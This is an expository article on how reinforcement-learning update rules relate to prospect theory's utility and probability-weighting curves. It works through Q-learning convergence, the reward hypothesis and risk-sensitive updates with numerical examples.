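# Does reinforcement learning produce linear utility and probability weighting? Learned values, choices and reports

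## Utility, probability weighting and learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which may be an animal, a person or a computer program, takes an action, receives a reward (a number that rates the result), and adjusts how it acts next time. Decision theory is the study of choice under risk and uncertainty. It uses a utility function to describe how much a bigger prize matters to an agent, and a probability weighting function to describe how much a better chance of winning it matters. This raises the question of what shape the two functions take once an agent has learned from reward. The standard learning rule averages past rewards, which suggests that both are straight lines, but people choosing between gambles with stated odds tend to choose as if both were curved.

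The reward is the number the learner receives after an action. In a laboratory it may stand for points, money or drops of juice. In some AI systems it comes from a reward model, a network that developers train on human judgements and then use to train another model.

### One choice, two curves

An agent chooses between 1 point for sure and a lottery that pays 10 points with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the lottery this is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 point, the same as the sure option. An agent is risk-neutral if it is indifferent between a lottery and its expected value for sure. A risk-averse agent would take the sure point here, and a risk-seeking one would take the lottery.

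An agent can depart from indifference because of how it values the 10 points. Its utility function describes how much an outcome of a given size is worth to it, and is linear if doubling the outcome doubles its worth. Suppose that x points are worth x^0.88. Then 10 points are worth only 7.6 times as much as 1 point, so a 10% chance of them is worth 0.76, less than the sure point's worth of 1. The lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values as much as the lottery, is 0.73 points. Expected utility theory, for decades the standard account of choice under risk, allows a curved utility function but weights each outcome's utility by its actual probability.

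The agent may also give the 10% chance a weight other than 0.1. Probability weighting is the curve w(p) that gives the weight a probability p carries in choice, and it is linear if w(p) = p. An agent with linear utility that gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.186 has a certainty equivalent of 1.86 points for the same lottery, so it would give up the sure point to play. It can choose this way even if it knows that the chance is one in ten.

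### Prospect theory's two functions

Prospect theory is the best-known account in which both curves bend. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the two curves explicit formulas. Outcomes count as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, such as what the person has now, and their worth is

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

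v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0).

The exponent α sets the curvature for gains: at α = 1 the curve is straight, and below 1 each further point adds less than the one before. The exponent β does the same for losses. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion, the extra weight of a loss over a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ, so winning 10 points is worth 7.6 and losing 10 is worth −17.1. They call v the "value function", but in reinforcement learning that phrase means a learner's estimates of future reward, so "utility function" is a less ambiguous name for v.

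The weighting function for gains is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

At γ = 1 the denominator equals 1 and w(p) = p. As γ falls below 1 the curve bends into an inverted S, steep near 0 and near 1 and shallow in between. Losses have the same formula with their own parameter δ. The median estimates were 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With γ = 0.61 the formula gives these weights:

| Probability p | Weight w(p) |
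|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 0.05 | 0.132 |
| 0.10 | 0.186 |
| 0.25 | 0.291 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 |
| 0.75 | 0.568 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 |

People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, with the crossing point near p = 0.34. Tversky and Kahneman explain this pattern by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability matters less the further it is from impossibility or certainty. Raising a probability from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.186 to its weight, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.288, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds only 0.052. The formula is a fair approximation between about 0.05 and 0.95 but is less reliable closer to the ends, because people may greatly overweight a very small chance or ignore it.

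The value of a lottery with a single prize is w(p) × v(x). A 10% chance of 10 points has a value of 0.186 × 7.59 = 1.41, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of 1.48 points. The curved utility function alone would lower the certainty equivalent from the expected value of 1 to 0.73, and the weighting alone would raise it to 1.86. The weighting has the larger effect at this probability. At a 90% chance of 10 points, both curves lower the value, and the certainty equivalent is 6.8 against an expected value of 9. The pattern reverses for losses. A 10% chance of losing 10 points is as bad as losing 1.34 for sure, so the person would accept a sure loss larger than the expected loss to avoid the gamble. λ doesn't affect that figure because it multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. It matters only where gains and losses mix. Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function* connects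 the overweighting of small probabilities with the attraction of lottery tickets and the aversion to rare accidents.

When a lottery has several prizes, the 1992 version of the theory weights them by rank. The weight of a prize is w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing strictly better. Suppose a lottery pays 10 points with probability 0.1, 5 points with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The top prize gets a weight of w(0.1) = 0.186. The middle prize gets w(0.3) − w(0.1) = 0.132, which is less than its probability of 0.2. The theory therefore overweights unlikely extreme outcomes but can underweight a fairly improbable outcome in the middle of the range.

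In the formula above, γ changes both the curvature and the height of the curve. Other formulas use a separate parameter for each. Prelec proposed one, w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^c), where c sets the curvature and b sets the elevation (how high the whole curve lies). When b = c = 1, it is the straight line w(p) = p. The curve is an inverted S when c is below 1 and an S that underweights small probabilities when c is above 1. Pachur and Hertwig (2019), in *The weight of uncertain events*, use another two-parameter formula that separates curvature from elevation.

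### A learner with one number per option

These formulas don't involve learning. Garcia, Cerrotti and Palminteri (2021), in *The description–experience gap*, point out that prospect theory specifies what the chooser maximises but leaves open which mental operations produce the choice. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts by specifying a mental operation.

The simplest learner keeps one number for each option, the Q-value, which is its stored estimate of what choosing that option will bring. After a choice it subtracts the Q-value from the reward r. The difference, r − Q, is the prediction error. The learner then moves the Q-value by a fraction a of the prediction error, and this fraction is the learning rate:

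Q ← Q + a(r − Q).

Psychologists call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses it as its standard example of a learning model. In a task with several steps, such as a maze, an action also affects what the agent can get afterwards. The full prediction error is therefore the reward, plus the discounted value of what follows, minus the Q-value. Discounting multiplies that later value by a number between 0 and 1, so that later reward counts for less. Nothing follows a single choice between a point and a lottery, so the extra term is zero.

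Let a learner with a = 0.2 and a starting Q-value of 0 choose the lottery five times and win on the second:

| Trial | Reward | Q before | Prediction error | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.28 | −1.28 | 1.024 |

The last figure is so close to the expected value of 1 only by luck. A sixth trial would take it to 0.82 without a win and 2.82 with one. Five trials cannot establish where Q goes over many trials, which requires a proof. The learning rate determines how long the win continues to affect the Q-value. With a = 1, the Q-value would equal the latest reward, and with a = 0.01, the win would have moved it only from 0 to 0.1.

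This procedure uses neither of prospect theory's curves. The learner applies no utility function to the reward and stores no probability, so the 10% probability affects learning only through how often wins occur. Garcia and colleagues conclude that a learner's attitude to risk is an indirect result of how past outcomes affect later choices. "Linear" describes how such a learner ends up choosing, because it contains no utility or weighting function that could be linear.

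Q-values still have to become choices. A learner that always took the option with the highest Q-value would seldom find out that it had underrated another one. Many models therefore use the softmax rule, which makes better-looking options more likely without making them certain. For the lottery L and the sure point S,

P(choose L) = exp(Q_L/T) / [exp(Q_L/T) + exp(Q_S/T)].

T is the temperature, and many papers write the rule with its inverse, 1/T. If the learner already has a Q-value of 1 for the sure point, and T = 1, it chooses the lottery with probability 73% after trial 2, when the lottery's Q-value is 2. The probability falls to 57% after trial 4, and would be 45% after a sixth trial without a win. After trial 2, the learner would be almost certain to choose the lottery with T = 0.1, but would choose it with a probability of only 52% with T = 10. The choice probabilities depend only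 on the differences between Q-values, divided by T. If an experimenter multiplied all the rewards by ten and T stayed the same, the learner would choose the option with the higher Q-value much more consistently.

### Described options, experienced options

In a decision from description, the agent chooses between options with stated outcomes and probabilities, such as "a 10% chance of 10 points". The choice depends on language, arithmetic or reading a pie chart, and the agent often makes it only once, without ever seeing the result.

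In a decision from experience, the agent knows the options only from outcomes it has seen. For example, the lottery may be an unmarked button that gave 10 points on one of the last eight presses, and the agent isn't told the probability.

Prospect theory was based on choices between described options, while the Q-value update applies to options learned about through experience. People's choices can differ between the two settings, so a utility or probability weighting curve estimated in one may not hold in the other.

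### Learned, revealed and reported value

"What the lottery is worth to the agent" can mean several things. One is the learned value, which training has left in the agent and which drives its choices. In the simple learner this is the Q-value, which anyone with access to the program can look up. A person or a large neural network may have no such stored value to look up.

The revealed value consists of the utility and weighting curves that an observer fits to the agent's choices. The reported value is what the agent says an option or outcome is worth, or how likely it says it is. Research on people has long used both. *How people know their risk preference* describes a revealed-preference tradition, common in economics, which studies choices in the field and between monetary lotteries. It also describes a stated-preference tradition, common in personality and clinical psychology, which asks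 people how willing they are to take risks.

Learned values, choices and reports can differ even in a small example. Suppose a person learns as the table shows and has just won on trial 2. Her learned value for the lottery is 2 points. If that moment could be repeated many times, she would choose the lottery 73% of the time. If asked, she might say the lottery is worth 1 point, because a friend has told her the odds and she can calculate the expected value.

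### Fitting curves to choices

To find the revealed value of a lottery, an observer needs choices that show how much the agent would take in exchange for it. In Tversky and Kahneman's procedure, a computer displayed a lottery beside seven sure amounts, and the person indicated whether she preferred each amount to the lottery. The computer then showed seven more amounts, closer together, to narrow the range. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest sure amount she accepted and the highest she rejected. It is a revealed value rather than a reported one because she never named a price herself.

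Let c be the certainty equivalent of a lottery that pays x with probability p, so that v(c) = w(p) × v(x). If the utility function v is linear, then w(p) = c/x, and plotting c/x against p gives the weighting curve. A risk-neutral agent's points fall on the diagonal.

A single certainty equivalent does not determine both utility and probability weighting. Suppose an agent's certainty equivalent for a 10% chance of 10 points is 1.8. If utility is linear, the weight of the 10% chance must be 0.18. If utility has an exponent of 0.88, the weight must be 0.22. Linear weighting also fits if the exponent is 1.34, which makes utility bend upwards. Changing the size of the prize does not help if utility is a power function, because the ratio c/x then stays the same. To separate utility from weighting, the observer needs lotteries with two different prizes above zero, such as 50 or 150 points, or an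 assumption about the shape of w. For the same reason, risk neutrality does not prove that both curves are linear. An agent with an exponent of 0.88 and a weight of 0.132 on a 10% chance is also indifferent in the opening example.

With enough lotteries, the observer can choose formulas for the two curves and search for the parameter values that best fit the data. Tversky and Kahneman did this for each person separately, using nonlinear regression. They also warned that any such fit tests the theory and the chosen formulas together, so a poor fit does not show which is wrong.

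Real choices are noisy, so a common alternative is to fit a model to the choices directly. The observer assumes a rule such as softmax and finds the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. If an agent took the lottery on three of four identical occasions, the best-fitting choice probability is 3/4, which under softmax requires the lottery's value to exceed the sure option's by 1.1 × T. The choices determine only the ratio of this difference to T, so a strong preference with much noise can fit them as well as a weak preference with little noise.

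The observer can fit a learning model in the same way, by finding the learning rate and temperature that best account for a sequence of choices. The observer can then run the fitted model through the same trials to estimate the hidden Q-values at each point. Wilson and Collins call the first step parameter estimation and the second latent variable inference. The observer can also fit prospect theory's curves to the same choices, and the fit will return values for α and γ even if the agent was a simple learner with neither parameter.

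## Theory: why the standard update learns expected value

Over many trials, the Q-value of a 10% chance of 10 points on average approaches the expected value of 1 point. Whether the Q-value itself settles there depends on the learning rate.

### A shrinking learning rate

Suppose the learning rate is 1/n on the nth occasion that the learner tries an option. The update is then

Q_n = Q_{n−1} + (1/n)(r_n − Q_{n−1}).

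Multiplying both sides by n gives nQ_n = (n − 1)Q_{n−1} + r_n. So nQ_n is the running total of the rewards, and the Q-value is their average. The starting value has no effect because the first learning rate is 1. With one win of 10 on the second of five trials, as in the earlier example, the Q-values would be 0, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2.

Suppose an option gives a reward of x with probability p and nothing otherwise. After k wins in n trials, the Q-value is x × k/n. By the law of large numbers, k/n tends to p, so the Q-value tends to px. Doubling either the reward or the probability doubles this limit. In prospect theory's terms, v(x) = x and w(p) = p. The standard deviation of the Q-value is x√(p(1 − p)/n), which for a 10% chance of 10 points is 0.3 after 100 trials and 0.03 after 10,000.

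There is another way to find px, which also works for other learning rates. The Q-value has no tendency to rise or fall when the average prediction error is zero:

p(x − Q) + (1 − p)(0 − Q) = px − Q = 0.

At Q = 1, a win produces an error of 9 with probability 10% and a loss produces an error of −1 with probability 90%, so the average error is zero. In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) start from a more general condition, in which a function transforms each error before averaging. A curved function changes the Q at which the average is zero. If the function is a straight line through zero, that Q is the ordinary mean, and the probability weighting they derive is w(p) = p.

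### A constant learning rate

*Model-Free Methods*, a textbook chapter, notes that constant learning rates are common in reinforcement learning. With a constant rate a, the update is Q_n = (1 − a)Q_{n−1} + a·r_n, and taking the average over all possible sequences of rewards gives

E[Q_n] = px + (1 − a)^n (Q_0 − px).

The effect of the starting value Q_0 shrinks towards zero, so the long-run mean is still px. But the Q-value itself never settles, because each new reward moves it by the same fraction of the error. If σ² is the variance of the reward, and the rewards on different trials are independent, then

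Var(Q_n) = (1 − a)² Var(Q_{n−1}) + a²σ².

In the long run the variance is the same from one trial to the next. Calling it V and solving V = (1 − a)²V + a²σ² gives

V = σ² × a/(2 − a).

For the lottery, σ² = 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9. With a = 0.1, the Q-value has a long-run mean of 1, a variance of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.69. An average of (2 − a)/a trials, here 19, has the same variance, so the Q-value reflects roughly that much experience.

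| Learning rate | Long-run mean | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of trials | Trials to halve the effect of Q_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.21 | 199 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.69 | 19 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 1 |

A high learning rate therefore lets the learner adapt quickly if the odds change, but makes the Q-value noisier while the odds stay the same. The noise is also skewed. With a = 0.1, a win raises the Q-value by about 1 point and each loss then lowers it by a tenth of its current value, so it is below 1 somewhat more often than above.

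These formulas count only the trials on which the learner tries the option. They describe an average over many learners or a long period, but a learner chooses using its current Q-values. Small samples and a tendency to stop trying options after bad luck can therefore make its choices deviate from expected value, even though the update is linear.

### Rewards that arrive later

In a task with several steps, the learner's situation at each step is its state. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Let R(s, u) be the average reward for action u in state s, and d the discount factor. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

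Q\*(s, u) = R(s, u) + d × Σ P(s′ | s, u) × max Q\*(s′, u′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions u′ available there. Suppose a door leads to a prize room with probability 20% and otherwise to the exit. In the prize room the agent can press a button that gives 10 points half the time, or take 4 points for sure. Pressing is worth 5, more than the sure 4, so with d = 0.9 the door is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.9. A single 10% chance of 10 points, received one step later, would be worth the same, so splitting the probability over two steps doesn't change the value to this agent.

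If the sure amount rose to 6, the agent would take it, and the door would be worth 1.08. Below 5, the sure amount has no effect on the door's value, and above 5, each extra point adds 0.18. The agent is risk-neutral, but the door's value is a bent line in that one reward because the agent can take the better option later. Doubling all the rewards still doubles every value.

Reward enters the equation only through its average, R. Shen and colleagues note that in the standard problem one can replace a random reward with its mean for each state and action, but a risk-sensitive agent must also account for the spread.

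An agent that knew all the probabilities could start with any guess at the values and apply the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly, a procedure called value iteration. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does the same from experience, without knowing the probabilities:

Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + a[r + d × max Q(s′, u′) − Q(s, u)].

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) explain in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* why an update can use the value of one observed next state instead of the probability-weighted sum over all possible next states. The environment produces each next state with its true probability, so the value of the observed state is an unbiased estimate of that sum.

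### When Q-learning converges

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the Q-values converge to Q\* with probability 1. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1 and a separate table entry for each state and action. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each state-action pair, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

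If the learning rates have a finite sum, the estimate can stop short of the right value. With rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the starting value's weight in the estimate never falls below half. If the squares of the rates have an infinite sum, the noise in the estimate may never shrink to zero, as happens with a constant rate. Rates of 1/n avoid both problems because their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

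In their proof, Watkins and Dayan represent the learner's history as a deck of cards. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate for one step. To play an action in a state, a player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action. She then flips a coin whose probability of heads is the card's learning rate. If it lands tails, she discards the card and keeps looking. If it lands heads, she receives the card's reward and moves to its next state, where she continues with only the cards below. If she runs out of cards, she receives the starting Q-value.

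The learner's Q-values are exactly the best achievable expected values in this card game. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real environment, so the Q-values approach Q\*. When the learner values a lottery using a learning rate of 1/n, every card is equally likely to be played, so the Q-value is the sample average. With a constant rate of 0.1, the latest card has a 0.1 chance of being played, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081.

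Jaakkola and colleagues give a more general proof, which uses the fact that value iteration is a contraction. Averaging over next states and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase the largest error in the values, and multiplying by the discount factor d shrinks it. With d = 0.9, a largest error of 10 falls to at most 9 after one round, 8.1 after two and less than 0.1 after 44. Q-learning adds noise to this process, and the conditions on the learning rates make the noise average out. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, extends the result to unbounded rewards with finite variance and lets the choice of the next action depend on past experience, as it does in a real learner.

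Q-learning's update uses the best next action even if the learner takes a different one, so the theorem doesn't require a particular way of exploring. Singh et al. point out that convergence proofs must specify more about exploration when a learner updates only from the actions it actually takes.

A constant learning rate can also bias the learned values in sequential tasks. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (Zhang and Xie, 2024) shows that the Q-values keep fluctuating around a mean that generally differs from Q\* by an amount roughly proportional to the rate. The proportional part comes from the dependence between successive steps. A smaller error can remain without that dependence because taking a maximum is nonlinear. When Zhang and Xie ran Q-learning on two small grid worlds with rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the error remaining in the averaged Q-values grew roughly in proportion to the rate.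 Running the learner at two rates and extrapolating to a rate of zero therefore removes most of the error.

If the learner's behaviour stays the same, doubling all rewards and starting values also doubles this bias, so the bias does not amount to a curved utility function. But because of the bias, the exact result for a single lottery, a long-run mean of px at any constant learning rate, does not hold for every Q-value in a longer task.

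### Networks in place of tables

Most large problems have too many states for a table, so developers estimate the Q-values with a neural network or another function with adjustable parameters. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, and Watkins and Dayan state that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a look-up table. Because states share parameters, an update for one state can introduce errors in the estimates for others. Those estimates are then used to compute the targets for later updates, which can carry the errors further.

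In a one-step problem, a network trained to minimise the average squared prediction error can learn the mean reward, px, if it has enough flexibility and data. Limited flexibility can still produce apparent probability weighting. Suppose a network learns three lotteries that pay 10 points with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a penalty on large parameters pulls each estimate a fifth of the way towards their average of 5. The estimates are then 1.8, 5 and 8.2 instead of 1, 5 and 9. An observer who assumed linear utility would conclude that the network overweights the small probability and underweights the large one.

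### Learners without a single Q-value

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly and need no stored value for each option. Let q be the probability of choosing a lottery that pays x with probability p, and y the sure alternative. The average reward is J = q·px + (1 − q)y. If the adjustable parameter z is the log-odds of choosing the lottery, then

dJ/dz = q(1 − q)(px − y).

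The learner doesn't know px, but it can follow this slope using only the rewards it receives. After choosing the lottery it adds a·r·(1 − q) to z, and after choosing the sure amount it subtracts a·r·q. The average change in z is the slope above multiplied by a. On average, the learner therefore becomes more likely to choose a 10% chance of 10 points over a sure 0.9 points, and less likely to choose it over a sure 1.1. Against a sure 1 point the average change is zero, though a lucky run can still shift the learner's choices. In longer tasks the same method replaces r with the total discounted reward that follows the action.

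A policy-gradient learner is also indifferent at the expected value, but it differs from a softmax Q-learner in how strongly it comes to prefer the better option. A softmax learner with Q-values of 1 and 0.9 and a temperature of 1 chooses the better option 52% of the time, however long it trains. Policy-gradient updates, on average, keep raising the probability of the better option until the learner chooses it almost always.

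Distributional reinforcement learning stores an estimate of the whole distribution of rewards. For the lottery, a simple version stores the probability P of getting 10 points. After a win it moves P up by a(1 − P), and after a loss it moves P down by aP. The mean of the stored distribution is 10P, which rises by a(10 − 10P) after a win and falls by a × 10P after a loss, exactly as an ordinary Q-value would. If the learner chooses by the mean, as such learners usually do, the extra information does not affect its attitude to risk.

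A designer could instead have the learner use the same stored distribution to rank options by the average of their worst 50% of outcomes. It would then value the lottery at 0 and always take the sure point. How a program stores the distribution can matter too. A program that keeps only the outcomes at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles would store five zeros for a 5% chance of 10 points. Their mean is 0, so the program would ignore the prize.

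### Linear in reward, curved in money

All these results concern the reward, which need not be proportional to money or to anyone's welfare. Suppose a designer pays the learner a reward of m^0.88 for winning m dollars. The Q-value of a 10% chance of $10 then tends to 0.76, compared with 1 for a sure dollar, as for the agent with curved utility in the opening example. The learner is risk-averse about money even though it uses the standard update. If the designer instead capped the reward at 1, the Q-value of the 10% chance would tend to 0.1. Neither change affects the weighting of probabilities, because the learner still averages the rewards it receives.

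In a task with several payments, the designer must also decide whether to apply the curve to each payment or to the total. With an exponent of 0.88 applied to each payment, two payments of $5 give a total reward of 8.24 and one payment of $10 gives 7.59, so the learner would choose the two smaller payments even when no risk is involved. To train the learner on the curved value of its total winnings instead, the designer would have to set the reward at each step to the increase in that value. That reward depends on what the learner has already won, so the state has to include the running total.

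### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which states that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. The hypothesis is about which goals a designer can express, whereas the convergence theorem describes what a learner does with a given reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

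Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, interpret a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step, with a discount factor that may also depend on that step, can express the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility supplies four of them:

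- Completeness: the ranking covers every pair of lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A and C is at least as good as the same mixture of B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

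These four axioms guarantee that each history can be assigned a utility so that a lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of those utilities. The independence axiom makes probability weighting linear. With only these four, the designer can use the increase in utility at each step as the reward, but that reward may depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor d(t) between 0 and 1. The utility U of step t followed by history h is then r(t) + d(t)U(h), the same sum as in the Bellman equation. None of the axioms requires reward to be linear in money.

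*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a similar result and describes a case where the hypothesis is true almost by definition. If the goal is to follow one fixed rule that assigns an action to each state, the designer can set the reward to +1 for obeying the rule and −1 for breaking it.

Goals that involve risk are harder to fit. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example in which an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Its objective is the average total reward minus k times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If k is above 2, the second policy is better, but the agent has to remember the first reward to follow it. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth axiom and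 solve it by adding the earlier reward to the state.

That repair reproduces the best policy in this task, but not the variance penalty in general. Getting 0 for sure and getting 2 for sure both have zero variance, while a coin flip between them has a variance of 1. With k = 2, the coin flip scores 1 − 2 = −1, below both sure outcomes, even though it never gives less than 0. An average of the utilities of 0 and 2 can't be lower than both, so expected utility can't produce that ranking, and the penalty also violates independence.

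In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) accept the theorem, which Abel helped to prove, but question whether every goal should have to satisfy its axioms. The completeness axiom requires that, of any two experiences, either one is better or both are equally good. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they argue that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable at all. They also object that the independence axiom excludes the risk-sensitive preferences in the Allais paradox.

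In a standard version of the Allais paradox, people choose between $1 million for sure and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If winning nothing has a reward of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × r($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × r($5 million), and the second implies the reverse. No assignment of rewards to amounts of money satisfies both inequalities. Prospect theory can fit this pattern because its median weighting curve gives about ten times as much weight to the step from 99% to 100% as to the step from 10% to 11%.

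Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour people show in pursuing it. On that view, someone who makes the Allais choices may have a goal that satisfies the axioms but pursue it badly. Abel and colleagues allow that the sensitivity to risk may be part of the goal. A designer could try to represent that sensitivity by giving a lower reward for "nothing, after turning down a sure million" than for "nothing" alone. This works only if the state records the rejected option. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a designer could explain away almost any pattern of choice by describing the outcomes more finely. Abel and colleagues recommend that designers know what the axioms exclude and remain open to other ways of describing goals, but they do not propose abandoning reward.

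## Theory: what a nonlinear function in the update changes

The standard update leads to expected value because it moves the Q-value in proportion to the prediction error. A designer who wants a cautious learner, or a psychologist who wants a model that chooses as people do, can put a nonlinear function into the update. The function can act on the reward, on the prediction error, or on the whole target (the reward plus the discounted value of what follows). Only a function of the prediction error makes the learner weight probabilities nonlinearly in a single lottery.

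As before, the long-run value of a lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing is the Q at which the average change is zero. This value is exact if the learning rate shrinks over time and usually approximate if the learning rate is a small constant.

### A curve on the reward

Suppose the learner passes each reward through a utility function u, with u(0) = 0, before learning from it:

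Q ← Q + a[u(r) − Q].

Q then tends to p·u(x), so utility is curved and probability weighting stays linear, as with the earlier reward of m^0.88 for winning m dollars. Shen and colleagues use this update as their expected-utility model, which they compare with a learner that transforms the prediction error.

The Q-value is now in units of utility, so finding the certainty equivalent requires inverting the utility function u. If u is the square root, a 10% chance of 10 points has a Q-value of 0.1 × 3.16 = 0.316. A sure 0.1 points has the same Q-value, so the certainty equivalent is 0.1, a tenth of the expected value. For a 50% chance of 10 points it is 2.5, and for a 90% chance it is 8.1. These certainty equivalents equal p²x, where p is the probability and x is the number of points. An observer who assumed linear utility would conclude that the learner weights p by p², although the learner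 does not distort probabilities.

### Different learning rates for good and bad surprises

In 2002, Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a simple function of the prediction error. The learner multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ is between −1 and 1 (as stated in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ortega, 2021). When κ is positive, a bad surprise moves the Q-value further than a good surprise of the same size.

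Let k be the learning rate for bad surprises divided by the rate for good ones, so k = (1 + κ)/(1 − κ). The average change is zero when

p(x − Q) = k(1 − p)Q,

which gives Q = w(p)·x with

w(p) = p / [p + k(1 − p)].

For k = 2 (κ = 1/3), probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 get weights of 0.053, 0.333 and 0.818. For k = 1/2, they get weights of 0.182, 0.667 and 0.947. The rule divides the odds of winning, p/(1 − p), by k, so the weighting curve lies entirely below the diagonal when k is above 1 and entirely above it when k is below 1. Unequal learning rates can therefore make a learner pessimistic or optimistic, but they can't produce an inverted-S curve.

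Utility stays linear. A sure reward of y soon stops being a surprise, so its Q-value settles at y whatever k is. The Q-value of a lottery is therefore its certainty equivalent. Doubling the prize doubles both the good and bad surprises, so the Q-value at which they balance also doubles. In this lottery, the long-run mean of the Q-value is exactly w(p)·x even at constant learning rates, provided that the Q-value stays between 0 and x.

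A single lottery may not distinguish this learner from one with curved utility. With k = 3, this learner values a 50% chance of 10 points at 2.5, as the square-root learner does. If an experimenter adds 100 points to both outcomes, the learner with k = 3 values the gamble at 102.5, because the surprises are the same size as before. The square-root learner values it at 104.9, close to the mean of 105, because the square root is nearly straight between 100 and 110. Shen and colleagues make the k = 3 learner's pattern an axiom called translation invariance, under which adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the value.

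As κ approaches 1, the weight of any probability below 1 approaches zero, so the learner values the lottery by its worst outcome. As κ approaches −1, it values the lottery by its best outcome. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) tested the rule on the control of a tank, where risk meant the probability of violating a constraint. Changing κ made little difference to what the algorithm learned. It learned to keep the control at its specified value in every state, which maximised the return but did not address the constraint. The rule responds to variation in reward, so it can't avoid a risk that doesn't affect the reward.

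### A power of the prediction error

Instead of changing the rates, a designer can raise the size of each prediction error to a power m and keep its sign:

f(δ) = δ^m for δ ≥ 0

f(δ) = −(−δ)^m for δ < 0,

where δ is the prediction error and the update is Q ← Q + a·f(δ). With m above 1, large surprises count for more than their size. With m below 1, surprises of different sizes count more nearly alike.

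Shen and colleagues show that a learner of this general kind settles where the average of f(δ) equals a constant they call the acceptance level. With an acceptance level of 0, the condition for the lottery is

p(x − Q)^m = (1 − p)Q^m.

Taking the mth root of both sides and solving for Q gives Q = w(p)·x with

w(p) = p^(1/m) / [p^(1/m) + (1 − p)^(1/m)].

This closed form follows from Shen and colleagues' fixed-point equation when there is one prize and the powers are equal, though they do not give it. The value is again proportional to x, so only the probability weighting is nonlinear.

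With m = 2, the Q-value of a 10% chance of 10 points settles at 2.5. At that value, a win produces an error of 7.5 and a loss an error of −2.5. Squaring each error and multiplying by its probability gives 5.6 for both, so the upward and downward updates balance on average. At the expected value of 1, the products would be 8.1 for a win and 0.9 for a loss, so the Q-value would rise. The 10% chance therefore has a weight of 0.25, since the Q-value is 2.5 of the 10 points. With m = 0.5 the weight is 0.012, and the learner almost ignores the prize.

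The power m determines which kind of average the learner estimates. At m = 1, the learner estimates the mean. As m approaches 0, every surprise moves the Q-value by the same amount and the learner estimates the median, which is 0 for this lottery. As m grows, the Q-value approaches the midpoint between the best and worst outcomes, which is 5 here, however unlikely the win is.

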